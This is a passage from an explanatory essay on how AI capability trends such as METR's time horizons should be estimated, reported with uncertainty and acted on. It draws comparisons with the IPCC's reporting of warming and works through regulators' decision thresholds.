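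Greenblatt would still be roughly right at the low end of METR's range, because 80% of a 1.3-fold acceleration is a speed-up of about 1.24. Readers also can't check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR says the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

### Misses in the other direction

Zvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by AI Futures. The technology writer Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on research work inside OpenAI. In that data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implies.

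OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, as in METR's method, a rough calculation from these figures shows the 50% horizon rising from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

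The calculation can't give precise rates, because each curve is based on two points and only the 50% horizon for October lies within the tasks' two-to-eight-hour range. But it shows how Naam's claim can be true even if the 50% horizon is growing fast. Success rose more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. The calculation also gives a 50% horizon of hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks.

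This gap counts against forecasts that treat METR's benchmark trend as a measure of how much real research AI can do alone. It does not refute the trend itself, which was never a forecast of OpenAI's internal work. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that AI does worse on messier ones. *AI 2027* can be behind schedule on reliable work and ahead on the pace of model improvement, so a single grade would depend on how the grader weighted the two.

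### How many tests there have been

A forecaster's record is evidence only if the forecasts are independent, and most AI forecasts are not. In METR's series, all five models beat the seven-month forecast, but they share the same starting point, the same tasks and largely the same period of rapid progress. Cotra, Greenblatt and METR's team also missed in the same direction in the same year, so their misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. In an older example from Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, so adding more of those forecasts would not have cancelled the error.

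Even independent forecasts would not quickly show whether a forecaster's 95% intervals are reliable. Suppose the intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time. The chance of at most one miss in ten independent forecasts is still 38%, and that would look like a good record. If the same shock makes all ten forecasts hit or miss together, the chance of no misses is 80%.

Success over a few months is also weak evidence of success over several years. For the seven-month trend with transistor-like noise, the random-walk interval spans a factor of 2.8 either side of the forecast after nine months and a factor of about 11 after three years. Forecasts that assume doubling every three months and every four months differ by a factor of 1.7 after nine months, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and by a factor of eight after three years.

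## How to report a trend and its uncertainty

People shorten a trend claim each time they repeat it, usually dropping the uncertainty interval, the starting date and the list of models first. The details a claim needs depend partly on what counts as evidence for a trend, and statisticians disagree about that.

### Thresholds, intervals and predictions

In *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association warns that a p-value measures neither the chance that a hypothesis is true nor the size of an effect, and that a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence by itself. It also advises against basing a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

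Some statisticians still want to keep a fixed threshold. Analysts who choose it before seeing the data know how often they will mistake noise for a finding, such as 5% of the time, and they can't relax the standard once they know the result. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this error control in her comment on the statement, "Don't throw out the error control baby with the bad statistics bathwater". But a threshold can put nearly identical results on opposite sides. The 2024 bend in the ECI only just passes, so a tiny amount of serial correlation is enough to change the conclusion from "progress sped up" to "no evidence of a speed-up".

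Some researchers report an estimate with its interval and avoid the word "significant". In 2019 an editorial in the American Statistical Association's journal recommended dropping the term, and more than 800 researchers signed a comment in *Nature* with a similar aim. Unlike a p-value, an interval shows which rates of progress are compatible with the data. Critics such as the epidemiologist John Ioannidis replied that without rules fixed in advance, researchers would find it easier to present weak results as findings. Intervals depend on the same assumptions about errors as p-values, so an interval that ignores serial correlation is unreliable whether or not the report uses the word "significant".

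A third approach is to judge a trend by how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI did this when it compared growth curves, measuring their prediction errors at five forecast horizons, from only the next model to a year ahead. This avoids the artificial question of whether a slope is exactly zero, but it needs data from after the fit, and AI series have little of that.

A significance threshold is useful for a claim that a trend exists when the quantity might be flat, as the collision rate of automated vehicles might be, but it adds nothing when the quantity has doubled a dozen times. A claim about the rate of a trend needs an estimate and an interval. For a claim that a trend has changed, a test is useful because the trend may not have changed, provided the test's threshold accounts for the search for a break date. People usually care about a change because they want to extrapolate the new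 trend, and prediction error is a better guide than the test to whether they should.

### What to publish with a trend

Analysts should name the series, the rule for including models and the date of the data. For example, "Models that scored higher than every earlier model on the ECI, in data to 1 September 2026" is enough for someone else to rebuild the series. Without these details, readers can mistake a change in the list of models for a change in the pace of progress. Wasserstein and Lazar also ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran, because nobody can interpret a p-value selected for its size. That would include the 140 AI metrics that O'Neill and colleagues fitted and rejected.

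Analysts should also show the result for several starting dates and methods. A specification curve does this systematically. The analyst lists every defensible way of doing the calculation, leaves out near-duplicates, runs the rest and plots the results in order of size. The table gives 16 doubling times, in days, calculated from METR's January horizons.

| Horizons used | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, all five models | Same period, first and last only | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, all four models | Same period, first and last only |
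|---|---|---|---|---|
| As METR published them | 151 | 151 | 120 | 113 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 lowered by 20% | 155 | 159 | 138 | 130 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered by a third | 164 | 166 | 173 | 149 |
| Both changes | 168 | 176 | 214 | 181 |

The second row allows for the largest effect of METR's March correction, and the third assumes that METR's listed times for long tasks are 50% too long. The results range from 113 to 214 days, with a median of 157. Seven of the eight fastest results use the listed times, so timing more long tasks would settle more of the disagreement than choosing a better starting date. Someone could publish only the 113 or only the 214 without making a calculation error.

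A specification curve can also test a claim that the pace of progress has changed. The analyst simulates many series with a constant pace, runs every specification on each one, and checks how often at least as many specifications show a speed-up as in the real data. This guards against picking the one specification that shows a speed-up, but the analyst still decides which specifications are defensible.

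The interval around the slope should allow for serial correlation, measurement error and the search for a break. One way to do this is by simulation:

1. Take the fitted trend as true and simulate a score for every model, with correlated errors around the line.
2. Add measurement error by drawing tasks at random, using the same draw for all the models so that they share its effects.
3. Search for the break date again and refit the trend.
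4. Repeat this a thousand times and report the middle 95% of the doubling times.

The scatter around the line already contains some measurement error, which the analyst has to subtract before the first step. A short series is not enough to determine how strong the correlation is, so it is better to publish intervals for several values, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5. TasteVal's bootstrap already repeats the search for the break date in every resample. Intervals built this way are wider, which makes it harder to mistake a run of good models for a change of pace.

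A forecast needs its own interval, because a range based only on the slope's uncertainty is too narrow. For the five METR horizons, the least-squares interval for the slope alone implies a horizon of 20 to 41 hours a year after Claude Opus 4.5, while the full forecast interval is 9 to 79 hours.

Analysts should also state a prediction before the next model is released. It has to be specific enough to be wrong, because any new record looks like confirmation of an upward trend. After seven months, forecasts based on four-month and seven-month doubling times differ by 0.75 doublings. Models typically fall about 0.35 doublings above or below the trend line, so even one new model would be informative if the starting level is well established.

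Finally, publishers should keep every dated version of the data. The ECI re-estimates old scores when new results arrive, so a trend can steepen without any new model. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this in TasteVal by comparing models with three fixed references (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5), so old scores stay the same. But this also preserves any error in the links between the references, and those links differ up to ninefold from task to task. Keeping old versions lets a publisher improve its estimates and still show readers how much of a change comes from revision.

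### How climate scientists report warming

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already follows most of these practices. *Low-Pass Filters and Linear Trends*, an appendix to its 2007 assessment, warns that adding or removing a few points can change a linear trend markedly. In 2013 the panel kept the straight line because it was simple and worked for every dataset, but widened the interval to allow for first-order autocorrelation. According to a copy of the text on the wiki site Fandom, the panel also fitted a smooth curve as a check and explained that the interval covered only sampling uncertainty in the trend, while the spread between datasets showed the effect of different ways of building the record.

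In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC switched its headline warming figure from a linear trend to the difference between two period averages. Warming between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020 was 1.09°C, with a 90% range of 0.95 to 1.20°C, which the panel calls the "very likely" range. The IPCC presents each key finding either as a fact or with a stated level of confidence.

The 2021 assessment is an especially useful model for handling revised data. The 2013 report had estimated warming to 1986–2005 at 0.61°C, and the IPCC re-estimated it at 0.69°C with better records, so the 2021 assessment attributes 0.08°C to improved knowledge. Its estimate for 2011–2020 was 1.09°C, and would have been 1.01°C without that revision. The 2013 report's estimate for its latest decade, 2003–2012, was 0.78°C, so about a quarter of the increase between the two reports came from the revision and the rest from later warming.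 An ECI report could divide its own changes in the same way by scoring the old list of models with the new method.

The panel is equally open about its choice of data. It lists eight global temperature datasets, of which four meet all its criteria, and warns that they are not fully independent. Three of the four use the same record of sea surface temperatures. When the panel corrected the chapter's sentence on sea level, it printed the old wording next to the new, so readers can see that both the recent rate of rise and the period it covers changed, from 3.25 mm a year for 1993–2018 to 3.69 mm a year for 2006–2018.

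Some of this doesn't transfer to AI, mainly because AI series are much shorter than global temperature records, which have more than 160 yearly values. In a series of 15 models with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the panel's kind of correction would typically widen the interval by a factor of about 1.3 when it should be 1.7. Period averages don't work well either. METR's longest time horizon rose more than fivefold between February and November 2025, so an average for that year would describe almost no model.

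Climate scientists can also estimate natural variation from physical simulations. The IPCC used 114 of them for its 2013 report, but nobody has a comparable simulator of AI progress. Satellites and ocean floats provide further checks on the temperature record, while most AI capability series draw on the same few benchmarks and models.

### One claim written three ways

The summary "AI capabilities now double every three months (p below 0.001)" would misreport the TasteVal result in several ways. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight research tasks, which is much narrower than AI capabilities. Their p-value is for the hypothesis that one straight line fits the whole period, so it supports a change of pace but not the three-month figure. The summary also omits the uncertainty interval and the second measure, which shows no change of pace.

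A headline has room for the quantity, the approximate rate and the fact that it comes from one test:

> AI's efficiency at choosing research experiments doubled about every three months this year, one test finds

A policy memo should add the interval, the conflicting result and what would follow if the trend continued:

> On eight machine-learning research tasks, the computing time that the best AI models need to match a human expert has halved about every three months since December 2025 (plausible range 1.7 to 5 months). Before that, it halved about every 14 months. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear change of pace. The tasks can be scored quickly and clearly and use one chip, so the faster rate may not apply to research inside AI companies. If the faster rate continues for six months, the best model would need about a ninth of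 the expert's computing time, compared with about a third at the earlier rate.

A technical appendix should let a reader repeat the analysis and check the next prediction:

> The data, published in October 2026, are compute multipliers for 17 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Each model ran eight tasks six times, except for two models that each refused one task. We fitted separate log-linear trends before and after a break chosen by search. The largest F is 26.5, at 11 December 2025 (p < 0.001, from 3,000 series resampled from a single line). The test assumes independent errors, and the break would not be significant if their autocorrelation were about 0.5. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, differences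 between runs and the break date, but not from which models companies happened to release. Joining the two lines without a jump gives a recent doubling time of 2.5 months. Without the two newest models the estimate is 3.0 months, and the break is significant in 82% of resamples. The performance multiplier has no significant break (p = 0.12) and doubles every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). For the best model six months after Claude Opus 5.5, the recent trend predicts a compute multiplier of 9.2, or 5.3 to 27 from the slope's uncertainty alone, and the earlier trend predicts 3.1.

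For the last item, Jaffe and Sherburn would probably have to add a stronger reference, and they would need to choose it in advance. A multiplier of 9.2 is about seven times Claude Opus 5's, and they link their references only through models that score at most three times as high as each reference. Choosing the stronger reference after seeing the new model's results could move the score towards either prediction.

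### When to act on weaker evidence

A journal editor and a regulator can reasonably ask for different amounts of evidence about the same speed-up. If a regulator acts on a false alarm, developers may lose some weeks to extra testing. If it misses a real acceleration, safeguards may be too weak for the next models. Let *P* be the probability that the speed-up is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when

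$$P>\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, a 10% probability is enough.

The same reasoning applies to the threshold of a break test. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a speed-up, and a real one would be three standard errors in size. The table uses three of the thresholds given earlier for a searched break date, with their upper limits for false breaks, and counts half of those breaks as false speed-ups. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

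| t-value that triggers action | False alarms if nothing changed | Real speed-ups missed | Expected cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 3 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2.5% | 46% | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 1.9 | 13% | 14% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 | 32% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The strict threshold is best when a false alarm and a missed acceleration are equally bad, the middle one when a miss is three times as bad, and the loosest when a miss is ten times as bad. A regulator that adopts the 5% rule from academic journals is therefore assuming, probably unintentionally, that a miss is not much worse than a false alarm.

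The case against loose thresholds is that they make selective reporting easier. If an analyst applies the middle threshold to four independent metrics and nothing has changed, there is still a 43% chance that at least one will show a speed-up, and anyone who wants to argue for a speed-up could report only that metric. If the speed-up is real, there is a 44% chance that at least one metric will miss it, and a developer that would rather not act could cite that one instead. Both chances would be lower for related metrics, but the problem would remain.

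This is a good reason to fix the rule in advance, but not to make it strict. The developer or regulator would choose the metric, the threshold, the break date or search method, and the response before the next model arrives. The break date matters as much as the threshold, as the wide range of Anthropic's slope ratio shows. A loose threshold could trigger small, reversible steps, such as an extra round of evaluations, while delaying a release would need stronger evidence. Publishing every check, including those that triggered nothing, would let outsiders count the false alarms and judge whether the threshold was too loose.
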